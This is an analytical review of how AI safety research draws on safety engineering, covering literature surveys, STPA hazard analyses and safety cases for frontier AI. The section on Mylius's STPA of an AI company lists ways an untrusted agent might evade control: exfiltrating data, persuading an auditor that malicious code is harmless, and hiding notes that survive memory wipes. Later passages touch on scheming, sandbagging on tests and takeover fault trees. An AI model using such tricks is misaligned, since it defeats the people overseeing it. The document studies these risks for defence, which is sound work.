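Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Unsafe at any AUC* that concern about AI safety often rests on the incorrect assumption that AI is so novel that traditional concepts of safety won't work and "must be reinvented from scratch". They cite Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a 2008 work by Yudkowsky and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* by Hendrycks and colleagues as examples, but quote none of them.

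The charge is half right if, as seems likely, the Yudkowsky work is the published version of his chapter on AI. He neglected the safety engineers but did not argue that their concepts fail. The charge fits Bostrom better, at least judging by his 2002 paper, in which he treated the inability to rely on trial and error as unique to existential risk.

The criticism of Hendrycks and colleagues is misdirected. They cited Leveson and a few other works on safety engineering, gave reasons for thinking that the older methods wouldn't be enough for machine learning, and didn't propose discarding those methods. Their argument is weak, but Kroll and colleagues are wrong to call it an assumption.

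Fearnley and Habli, two researchers at the University of York, where Habli has long worked on safety assurance, took the opposite view. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they cite "Hendrycks et al. 2021" as an example of work that relies on established methods from safety science. They may have meant *Unsolved Problems*, but Hendrycks published more than one paper that year. If so, they overstated its reliance on safety science about as badly as Kroll and colleagues understated it.

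Kroll and colleagues make a stronger case when they describe how organisations fail. One example is a model that American health systems used to pick out high-risk patients for extra care. Its developers used the cost of a patient's past treatment to estimate how ill the patient was. Because less had been spent on Black patients for the same conditions, the model underestimated how ill they were. The developers had worried about bias but still didn't see that their choice of measure concealed it.

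But this is also a clear case of a wrong objective function, and it fits the definition of an accident in *Concrete Problems*. The two traditions would respond differently. A machine learning researcher would look for a better measure of illness. Kroll and colleagues would ask what in the organisation let a team concerned with bias miss the problem, and whether anyone outside the team was in a position to object.

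They also refuse to discuss risks from "hypothetical future inventions" because they hold that safety belongs to a particular system in a particular setting. An STPA analyst, who needs at least a sketch of a system, would sympathise. But the refusal is odd, since system safety began with missiles that had not yet flown. Someone who worries about superintelligence could reasonably answer that analysing a system before it is used is the part of system safety they most need.

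### What a database search can find

In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) made an early attempt to measure the field. They searched three databases for work published between 1985 and 2019, using phrases such as "AI safety", "adversarial examples" and "reward hacking", and adjusted the phrases until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant. They found that publication had grown significantly since 2015, with research on explaining AI decisions growing most.

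The 90% is the share of a search's results that are relevant, so it doesn't measure how many relevant papers the search missed. A search that returns 100 papers, 90 of them relevant, scores 90% even if it misses another 900 relevant papers that use different words.

Safety engineers often do use different words, and none of the search phrases contains "hazard analysis" or "safety case". Juric and colleagues also left out verifiability because they couldn't find a search that returned clean results. Formal verification was the part of engineering that MIRI and the *Concrete Problems* team cited most, so the survey omitted the field's best-documented link with engineers. But any paper that used the words "interpretable" and "artificial intelligence" could qualify. Decision trees and fuzzy systems were among the most common keywords, which suggests that the survey included a good deal of ordinary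 applied machine learning.

Juric and colleagues also wrote that much interesting work appeared only in preprints, blogs and blog comments, which made "reinventing more likely". They didn't test this, but they were sympathetic to the field and raised the same worry six years before Kroll did.

For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched for papers and also read them. Their query, finalised on 1 November 2023, required a term for AI, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word for some stage in a system's life. The search found 2,666 papers, and they added 117 more by following citations from 11 influential ones. After screening, they kept 383. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as training images with the wrong labels.

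The review openly excluded forum posts. It also excluded papers whose results applied only to one very particular field of use, which is less obvious but may matter more here. That is sensible for a review of general methods, but safety engineers usually analyse one system in one setting. A complete STPA of an insulin pump with learned dosing software might well have been excluded as too specific.

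Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh compared themes and concluded that AI safety naturally extends older work on the safety of technology. Papers on controlling an agent within constraints resemble control theory, papers on robust classifiers resemble reliability engineering, and papers on attacks resemble cybersecurity. These resemblances do not show that the researchers had read any control theory or reliability engineering.

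The resemblance to reliability engineering may even count against them. The first lesson Dobbe takes from Leveson is that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". A classifier that copes with bad labels is more reliable, but not necessarily safer. A system safety engineer could conclude from the many papers on noisy data that AI researchers had continued the engineering tradition Leveson spent her career arguing against.

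### Posts, abstracts and co-authors

Much of the early field wrote on forums, so a study that leaves out forum posts misses a lot of its work. *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) covers 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated site for alignment research, and 707 papers from the preprint server arXiv.

A language model turned the title and abstract of each paper into a list of 768 numbers. Forum posts often have no abstract, so Kirchner and colleagues used the opening paragraphs instead. A standard program sorted the texts into five groups, putting texts with similar lists together. The researchers named the groups after looking at who published most in each: agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment. They admit that the number five was partly their own choice. No group is about accidents or hazard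 analysis, but this is weak evidence of neglect, because a few dozen posts on the subject would have been absorbed into a larger group.

In the lists of prolific authors, Hendrycks ranks second in tool alignment with 17 items, just behind Steinhardt, and Shah is among the top five in value alignment with 25. Both had already drawn on Leveson's book, so some of the field's most prolific writers knew about safety engineering. If most of their colleagues did nothing with it, obscurity is unlikely to be the reason.

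Kirchner and colleagues also followed citations, but only from the 707 papers to other papers on the same server. This gave them 1,679 cited papers, which they used to train a program to tell alignment research from other AI research. Leveson's books, Perrow's *Normal Accidents* and the military standards are not on the server, so the study would not have recorded any citations to them.

The next two studies compare AI safety with AI ethics, the field concerned with fairness, accountability and present harms. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller 2025) measures collaboration between researchers. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They then mapped a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers,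 and reported that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field.

It takes some arithmetic to see what that figure covers. Let $S$ be the number of links between safety authors, $E$ the number between ethics authors, and $X$ the number that cross. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety authors' links stay within safety and 68.2% of ethics authors' links stay within ethics:

$$\frac{S}{S+X}=0.735, \qquad \frac{E}{E+X}=0.682.$$

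This makes $X$ about $0.361S$ and $E$ about $0.773S$, so the share of all links that stay within a camp is

$$\frac{S+E}{S+E+X}=\frac{1.773}{2.134}\approx 0.831.$$

The headline figure of "four out of five collaborations" works out exactly with only two kinds of author, yet 51% of the authors in the network had published on both subjects or written mixed papers. Roytburg and Miller presumably either left out those authors' links or assigned each author to one side, so the figure doesn't represent them as a separate group. The divide is still real, since random pairing with the same proportions would keep only about 51% of links within a camp.

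The network has no separate category for safety engineers. SAFECOMP, the conference that hosted the first WAISE workshop, isn't among the twelve conferences included, and an engineer who published at one of those twelve would have to count as safety, ethics or mixed. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship because they considered citations a noisy sign of influence. Co-authorship is a fair way to study who works with whom, but it can't show who had read Leveson.

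Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. They found that the two sets had grown more similar over the years, as measured by the cosine similarity between the vectors representing their text, and that most of the change was in the safety papers. They warn that this may be partly because researchers now write with AI tools, which make their prose more alike. Abstracts would also rarely show a borrowing from safety engineering as small as the one statistic that Hendrycks and colleagues took from Leveson.

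### Two borders for one field

The 2025 review found continuity with older safety work, while the critics found a field that had ignored that work. Both accounts can be accurate, because they use "AI safety" to mean different things. The critics mean a community, which they recognise by its forums, its funders and a few famous texts. The review includes any paper that matched its search terms and that its two authors judged relevant, including many by people who may never have heard of LessWrong.

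Some invented figures show how much this can matter:

| | Papers | Papers citing a safety engineering text | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness and control | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| Alignment | 80 | 2 | 2.5% |
| Both together | 380 | 62 | 16% |

A reviewer who counts all the papers would report that about one in six cites safety engineers, while a critic who counts only alignment papers would report one in forty. Both would be right, and more data wouldn't settle their disagreement, because it is about which papers to count.

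For their 2026 study, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh kept their original 383 papers and added 1,397 from the websites of 35 laboratories and institutes, including MIRI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Redwood Research, along with some individual researchers. The original papers made up about a fifth of the new collection. Noise and outliers, the largest group of risks in 2025, fell well down the list, and misspecified systems, such as those whose designers had chosen an unsuitable model, came top. Some of the change may come from a new labelling scheme that allowed up to three categories per paper, but much of it probably comes from sampling different researchers' work.

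In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the proposal that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They find this simple definition appealing but argue that it conflicts with how the field's own researchers and organisations talk.

The simple proposal would undercut much of the critics' case by counting an engineer at York who writes a safety case for a learned system, and everyone at WAISE, as AI safety researchers. The field as a whole then can't have ignored safety engineering. Defining the field by its forums and famous texts instead excludes engineers who work on AI almost automatically, which makes the finding that insiders don't use engineering methods partly true by definition. To test the charge fairly, researchers have to choose papers by a rule that doesn't depend on what those papers cite.

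The word "safety" raises a similar difficulty. Fearnley and Habli begin with what they call a dominant definition in safety science, freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to people's health, property or the environment. They argue that AI researchers and governments have broadened this definition to include other kinds of harm, such as social injustice and existential risk, and milder harms, such as loneliness and low mood. They take no position on whether this is progress.

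How far the meaning of "safety" has stretched depends on the starting definition. Leveson defines a loss broadly enough that a public authority wanting to prevent discrimination could add it to its list of losses. Human extinction would be a loss under even the narrowest definition, because it kills people. Fearnley and Habli answer that writers on existential risk also worry about people losing control of their future, which no engineer's list of injuries would cover. That is true, but it is only part of what those writers fear.

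### The count that is still missing

None of these five studies counts citations from alignment papers to safety engineering. Such citations have been counted in *Concrete Problems* (none in 170 references) and *Unsolved Problems* (five in 210), but these are only two papers, and they share two authors.

A larger count is feasible. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh have published their labelled list of 3,550 papers, so a researcher could fetch those papers' reference lists and search them for Leveson, Perrow, the main standards and the textbooks on FMEA and fault trees. Kirchner and colleagues have published about 53 million words of forum posts, papers and transcripts. Searching these for "fault tree" or "STPA" would find mentions by people who never write a reference list.

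The sample would have to be large. Suppose that 2% of alignment papers cite a safety engineering text. The chance that a random sample of 100 contains none of them is

$$0.98^{100}\approx 0.13,$$

so about one such study in eight would report that alignment researchers never cite safety engineers. With all 1,780 safety papers, the researcher could expect to find about 36, which is few enough to read one by one and sort into mentions, method citations and method use.

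The 1,770 ethics papers would make a useful comparison. Ahmed and her colleagues attributed the neglect partly to ideology, and Hendrycks and colleagues said they were writing for technical readers. Most ethics researchers don't share the ideology, so if they cite Leveson just as rarely, the habits of computer science conferences become the likelier cause. If they cite Leveson much more often, Ahmed's explanation becomes more plausible, though some of the difference might only reflect the influence of Dobbe and a few others who write for ethics researchers.

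## Hazard analysis and safety cases for frontier models, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, policy researchers and assurance specialists (engineers who judge whether a system is safe enough to use) began writing about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. If researchers' own training explains which methods they borrow, these newcomers should have brought hazard analysis with them. To a fair extent they did, though most of those who did worked outside the AI companies.

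Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, looked for techniques that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence could take from other industries. Both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy research institute. They began with an international standard on risk assessment, added techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and cut the resulting list of more than 100 to ten. They expected the ten to be "obvious to risk management professionals in other industries".

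They strongly recommended risk matrices, like the one Khlaaf had used for Codex, but only "encouraged" companies to try STPA, which they found very complex. They explained its steps using an aircraft's wheel brakes. As a possible application to AI, they suggested a scenario in which a researcher, after many conversations with a model, secretly comes to believe it is conscious and connects it to the internet to free it. This scenario is a good candidate for STPA's fourth step, but they didn't draw the control structure it would belong to.

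In their review, Koessler and Schuett left out techniques for making people reliable at routine tasks, because AI companies seemed to have no routine task that could cause a catastrophe if done badly. They added that this would change if companies asked staff to oversee a dangerous system. By 2025, researchers were designing arrangements in which an employee inspects an AI agent's suspicious work and decides whether to let it through. Doing this all day is a routine task, so the omitted techniques would suit it.

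In their survey of earlier work, Koessler and Schuett also found a hazard analysis that most AI safety researchers seem to have overlooked. In 2017 Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, the risk researcher Amodei had told about his reading, used fault trees to work out how a superintelligent AI might take over. Koessler and Schuett thought fault trees were too simple to use on their own for this, because they reduce everything to events that either happen or don't.

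### An STPA of an AI company

Simon Mylius carried out the kind of analysis that Koessler and Schuett had described. He wrote *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* during a fellowship at the same institute, with comments from John Thomas, who co-wrote the STPA handbook. The system he analyzed is an AI company whose developers use an AI agent to run research experiments. The agent can read and write code and browse the web, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy.

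Mylius took this scenario from a sketch of a safety case that Korbak and colleagues published earlier in 2025. The sketch is part of AI control, a line of research aimed at finding safeguards that would hold even if the agent tried to evade them.

Mylius listed six losses to the company, including lost research time and fines, and concentrated on the theft of its intellectual property. The matching hazard is that the agent sends sensitive data to somebody outside the company. He notes that a full analysis might add losses to others, such as damage to national security.

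The control structure contains people as well as software. A weaker model that the company trusts rates how suspicious the agent's work looks, and so does a second copy of the agent. A human auditor inspects the work in question. Another program wipes the agent's memory between tasks. A group of developers called the blue team maintains all these safeguards and can shut the agent down. Mylius then took each control action through STPA's four categories. For the shutdown, he got this:

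| How the action is unsafe | In the AI company |
|---|---|
| Not given | The blue team doesn't shut the agent down when it leaks data |
| Given when it should not be | The blue team shuts the agent down when it has leaked nothing |
| Given at the wrong time | The blue team delays the shutdown after an attempted leak |
| Applied too long | The blue team keeps the agent off after fixing the problem |

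In Mylius's scenario, the safeguards work well enough for the blue team to detect the agent's attempt to extract data in time to stop it. The team delays because the agent is in the middle of urgent research, and managers decide that closer monitoring will be enough until the task is done. The security staff disagree but have no authority to overrule the head of research, and the agent gets the data out.

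Other entries list tricks the agent might use. It might persuade the auditor that malicious code is harmless, especially if the same auditor always reads its work. It might also leave itself notes that survive the memory wipe by making small changes to files it is allowed to edit. Yampolskiy and Fox had doubted that constraints could hold a system clever enough to get around them. Mylius's analysis doesn't remove that doubt, because he could list only the tricks he thought of. But it shows that an analyst can use STPA on an agent that may be an opponent, and can find places where the company relies on just one person to stop the agent.

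Mylius also mistakenly lists an audit request as an unsafe control action when the audit returns the wrong answer. The request itself is safe, and the wrong answer belongs in the fourth step as a cause of trouble.

Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss, and he names several that the original sketch should address. But Korbak and colleagues did not intend their sketch to be exhaustive, and Mylius already had it when he began his analysis. A fairer test would give two teams the same description of a company and the same number of weeks, and let only one of them use STPA. Mylius also says that another systematic method might have found the same causes.

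### Learned software in three settings

Mylius had to imagine his company's safeguards, whereas Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, had chosen systems whose developers would talk to them. Rismani and Moon were at McGill University in Montreal and Dobbe was at Delft. They applied STPA to a Dutch program that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian insulin injector whose dosing software uses reinforcement learning, and text-to-image programs that artists use for storyboards.

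This took a lot of access. For the injector, Rismani met two researchers every month for eight months. For the image generators, she interviewed eight people and ran a workshop with fifteen.

They found that STPA's main ideas and steps apply to AI but need adapting, to a degree that depends on the kind of AI. A doctor could check the sepsis program by hand because it uses linear regression, a weighted sum, but nobody can check an image generator that way. Learned software in an insulin pump mainly complicates STPA's fourth step, but with an image generator the difficulties begin at the first step, which includes defining losses. Everybody agrees that a plane crash is a loss, but people disagree about which pictures do harm and to whom.

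Rismani and colleagues dealt with this by counting any disregard or violation of a stakeholder's values as a loss. This lets an analyst include an artist's livelihood as well as a patient's life, and it also means that the choice of stakeholders determines much of the result before the analysis begins. The researchers turned what they learned into PHASE, a guideline for other analysts.

### Safety cases for deployment decisions

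AI researchers took up safety cases faster than STPA. In 2024, Joshua Clymer, David Krueger and two colleagues published an influential proposal for using safety cases in AI. They noted that six British industries already used them. Their proposal focused on the decision to deploy and on catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage.

Britain's AI Security Institute started a research agenda on safety cases the same year, and its researchers based safety case templates on Clymer's framework. Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote safety cases into their safety policies.

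Feakins, Habli and Morgan replied in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) from the University of York, where Habli works on safety assurance and Morgan teaches law. They welcome the interest in safety cases but think AI researchers borrowed the name and left out much of the method. Clymer and others recommend safety cases because the method has worked in dangerous industries. Feakins and his co-authors argue that this reason no longer applies if the AI version drops the parts that made the method work.

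The AI safety cases that Feakins and his co-authors reviewed mostly argue that a finished model is safe because testers couldn't make it do anything terrible. Their biggest omission is everything before deployment. In aerospace, engineers start the safety case at the beginning of development and maintain it until the system is retired. They test engines by firing birds at them, and passing that test is part of the argument, but most of the argument is about the design decisions that made the engine strong.

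Clymer and colleagues had said that they were concentrating on deployment and that others could adapt the framework to decisions about training. Their focus is also partly excusable on practical grounds, because AI developers often can't predict what a change in training will do until they test the result, whereas an engine designer knows what a thicker blade will do. But developers still make training choices that affect safety, such as whether to leave dangerous biology out of the data, and a safety case could record their reasons.

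Feakins and colleagues also found a gap in one published template, which rests the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. The gap matters because a model that fails a hacking test may lack the skill, may have received poor instructions from the testers, or may have held back. An argument would require the template's writers to say which explanation they accept and why.

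Assurance specialists agree less about some of their other objections. Clymer and colleagues briefly suggested that reviewers read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and his co-authors reply that Britain's Ministry of Defence had considered risk cases and rejected them. But other assurance specialists recommend something very similar to counter wishful thinking, the weakness that the Nimrod inquiry found.

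The York researchers also drew a small safety argument in a standard notation. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The two hazardous events below it are a model that pretends to share its developers' goals and a model that helps somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each has arguments about development, deployment and what happens afterwards. It is a useful illustration, but both events come from the AI researchers' own sketches, even though Feakins and his co-authors say that safety work always begins by identifying hazards.

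They also meet a difficulty that insulin pumps don't raise. Safety engineers usually combine how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. If the harm is human extinction, Feakins and his co-authors note, its severity looks infinite, so even a negligible chance seems unacceptable. They turn to a British rule that a company must reduce a risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Some rough figures suggest how little this settles. With eight billion people alive, cutting the chance of extinction from two in a million to one in a million saves

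$$8{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 8{,}000$$

lives on average. Very few precautions would cost grossly more than that is worth, so the rule would demand almost all of them, provided that anybody could estimate the one in a million.

### Two outsiders and eight steps

Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of SRI International, a research institute in California, have spent their careers on critical systems and were among the first to propose structured safety cases. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) call themselves outsiders who are neither AI researchers nor developers, but Rushby wrote a report on assuring AI software in 1988, twelve years before MIRI was founded.

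They set out how engineers make something like an autopilot safe:

| Step | For an autopilot |
|---|---|
| Environment | Describe the aircraft, the weather, and the sensors and their faults |
| System requirements | Hold the altitude within a set range |
| Hazard analysis | Find dangerous circumstances, such as the nose dropping without a command |
| Safety requirements | Say how rare such events must be, and that no single fault may cause a catastrophe |
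| Requirements validation | Check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard |
| System specification | Describe how the autopilot will work |
| Verification | Show that the design and the code satisfy the safety requirements |
| Assurance case | Argue that all of this justifies putting the aircraft into service |

None of the company or government safety frameworks that Bloomfield and Rushby examined mentioned this process. The frameworks relied on weak evidence, such as red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into misbehaving. When a test found a problem, developers usually adjusted the model, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to a fox guarding the henhouse.

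The best exception they found was a 2024 proposal by David Dalrymple and colleagues for "guaranteed safe" AI, in which a program would check an AI's behaviour against a formal specification and a model of the world. The proposal covers the environment, the safety requirements and verification, but in their view it leaves out hazard analysis, requirements validation and the assurance case, which are the hardest steps and the most likely to fail.

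They say no modern aircraft has had an accident because of a failure in verification, although the industry relies mainly on code reviews and tests and does very little formal proof. They attribute every accident caused by a modern aircraft's systems to requirements that didn't deal with a hazard, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the design didn't properly account for a single faulty sensor. They give no tally, so this is expert testimony. If they are right, MIRI and the *Concrete Problems* team borrowed verification from engineering, the step that gives aviation the least trouble.

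Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that AI companies could not simply follow the eight steps. Nobody understands a learned model well enough to specify or verify it properly, and a company that sells a general-purpose model doesn't know where customers will use it. They suggest analysing a few representative uses in detail. They also suggest surrounding the model with simpler, well-checked programs that block dangerous actions, much as Klein had proposed for autonomous vehicles.

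More testing alone wouldn't be enough. Engineers of the most critical systems aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, which nobody can demonstrate by running the system. The confidence has to come from understanding the design, an understanding that AI developers lack.

### Layers that fail together

AI companies often answer that no single safeguard needs to be that good, because they use several. Engineers call this defence in depth, and the Swiss cheese diagram in *Unsolved Problems* illustrates it. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) credit the diagram to James Reason and ask whether the safeguards would fail in the same cases.

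If a company has ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten, and the failures are independent, all ten will fail together one time in ten billion. If the safeguards always fail together, that rises to one time in ten, and nine of them add no protection.

Real safeguards lie somewhere in between, and even a little overlap does a lot of damage. Keep each safeguard's failure rate at one in ten, but suppose that one time in a hundred a single cause, such as a model that knows when people are testing it, defeats all of them at once. In the other 99 cases out of a hundred, each fails independently with probability 1/11. The chance that everything fails is then

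$$0.01 + 0.99 \times \left(\frac{1}{11}\right)^{10} \approx 0.01,$$

or one in a hundred, which is a hundred million times worse than the independent figure.

Dung and Mai checked seven techniques for training or designing a safe AI against seven conditions under which a technique might fail, such as a sudden jump in AI abilities, or safety reducing performance so much that companies skip it. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many, but not all, of these weaknesses, and that researchers should value a technique more if it fails under different conditions from the rest.

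The study deliberately left out monitoring, safety tests and outside governance. A nuclear engineer would look to those layers for independence, since a guard at the gate and a reactor's cooling system share few weaknesses. The study therefore can't show that a company's whole defence would fail at once. The science news site Foom overstated the evidence when it reported that the conventional methods all tend to fail together in certain foreseeable situations.

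Dung is a philosopher and Mai a machine learning researcher. Dung told Foom that he was surprised and concerned that it had fallen to the two of them to write something so basic. He said "there has not been much systematic thinking" about what defence in depth would mean for AI, although several leading companies had promised it. He was right that the analysis was overdue, but the principle wasn't new to everyone. Bloomfield and Rushby warned the same year that engineers can't assume backup systems fail independently.

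### The International AI Safety Report

Governments had also started to use the older discipline's vocabulary. The first full International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts wrote for the Paris summit of February 2025, defines system safety much as Leveson would, as a matter of both management and engineering.

Dobbe objected within days that the report makes little use of the definition. Its glossary describes a system as one or more AI models plus components such as a user interface or a content filter, and leaves out people. It describes the safety of an AI system mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. System safety appears at the start of the chapter on reducing risk but not in the executive summary.

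Dobbe argues that this confuses safety with reliability. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but flying is still safe because pilots get fresh measurements and train for surprises. A face recognition program can be nearly perfect and still do great harm if a government uses it to persecute people. He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, because nobody can say whether a system is safe without knowing how it will be used.

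The report concentrates on technical methods by choice, as Dobbe acknowledges, and that is a fair defence. Bloomfield and Rushby offer a better answer to his conclusion. They agree that safety depends on the setting, and propose choosing some settings and analysing those.

John McDermid, the York safety specialist who had spoken at the AI safety workshop in Macao, is among the report's listed authors. His presence may help explain why the report defines system safety at all, but he was one specialist among 96 experts, and the report is not organised around the idea.

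### What AI companies publish

Mylius read the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI in 2025. The frameworks mentioned workshops, expert discussions and forecasts as ways to identify risks, but described no systematic hazard analysis. The companies may do more than they publish.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, looked at what more recent documents leave out. One of the four authors was at Oxford, one at the risk management organisation SaferAI, and two were independent. They built a description of a typical AI company from published frameworks, risk reports and laws, then applied STPA and two related methods to it. One of these, STECA, is meant for systems that exist only as a plan. The analyst goes through the plan and asks, for every control loop, who is in charge, what that person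 can do and how they find out what is happening.

They found about 50 gaps. The documents covered access controls, monitoring and code review in much more detail than who makes decisions. The documents named nobody to assess catastrophic risk, to report incidents, or to pause or restrict a model. They named someone who could widen a model's use before an audit, but nobody who could narrow it. Mylius's delayed shutdown could easily begin this way, with several people each thinking that someone else should shut the model down.

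Another problem is that a typical company's monitors may take 30 minutes to raise an alarm, even when they are working normally. At a hypothetical rate of one file a minute, an agent would change 30 files before anyone heard about the first.

Carlucci and colleagues claim only that outsiders can't check whether real companies have these decision-makers, not that the companies lack them. They add that different analysts would probably have drawn a different control structure. Papers in this small literature have begun to build on earlier ones. Carlucci and colleagues cite Mylius, as does *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which also cites Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*.

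Safety cases have made a little more progress inside the companies. Google DeepMind published an argument about scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried to use that argument as a customer would. They imagined a company that makes robots to work beside people and wants an AI agent to write the robots' code. The company would like a safety case for the agent that it could build into its own, but the researchers found that AI developers don't currently make these available. Bloomfield was by then working with an AI governance taskforce, so he was less of an outsider.

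Barrett and colleagues also worried that companies would let AI write their safety cases, and that managers would sign documents they didn't understand. They would require the person who decides to write a second, smaller case arguing that they understand enough to decide. That person would have to explain the system, predict what it will do, and list what they don't understand. Barrett and colleagues devised tests for this but hadn't yet asked anyone to take them.

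They also tested the method on a harder case, the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, and found that it could be applied there too. An assurance specialist helped examine the book's argument with the tools of safety engineering.

### Who did the analyses

| Work | Where the authors come from | Engineering sources | Level of borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
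| Koessler and Schuett | Policy institute | Risk standards, the STPA handbook, aviation safety | Method citation |
| Rismani and colleagues | Universities; Dobbe studied systems and control | Leveson's work, the STPA handbook | Method use |
| *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* | Fellowship at a policy institute | The STPA handbook, the Nimrod inquiry | Method use |
| Bloomfield and Rushby | Assurance of critical systems | Nuclear guidance, Perrow, work on assurance cases | Method citation |
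| Dung and Mai | Philosophy and machine learning | Reason, a review of defence in depth | Method use, with their own worksheet |
| Feakins and colleagues | Safety assurance and law | Defence standards, a safety case notation | Method use, in a small example |
| Carlucci and colleagues | University, risk organisation, independent | The STPA handbook, a thesis-style guide to STECA | Method use |
| Barrett and colleagues | AI governance taskforce and an assurance specialist | Bloomfield and Rushby's own method | Method use, on an invented company |

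Most entries in the second column are workplaces, which are a poor guide to training, as Khlaaf's career shows. Still, only some of the people who applied a method had a known background in assurance or control. Bloomfield and Rushby, the most experienced specialists on the list, wrote an overview and did not analyse any particular system.

None of these authors counted the safety engineers employed by any AI company or government institute, but there are signs of their influence in government. An analyst who modelled risks at Britain's AI Security Institute in 2024 later recalled that the team had started from one of Leveson's diagrams.

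Companies that know hazard analysis methods don't always apply them to frontier models. In 2021 Google published a trial of STPA on the reliability of its online services. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose repair would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. In 2025 Mylius found no systematic hazard analysis in Google DeepMind's safety framework.
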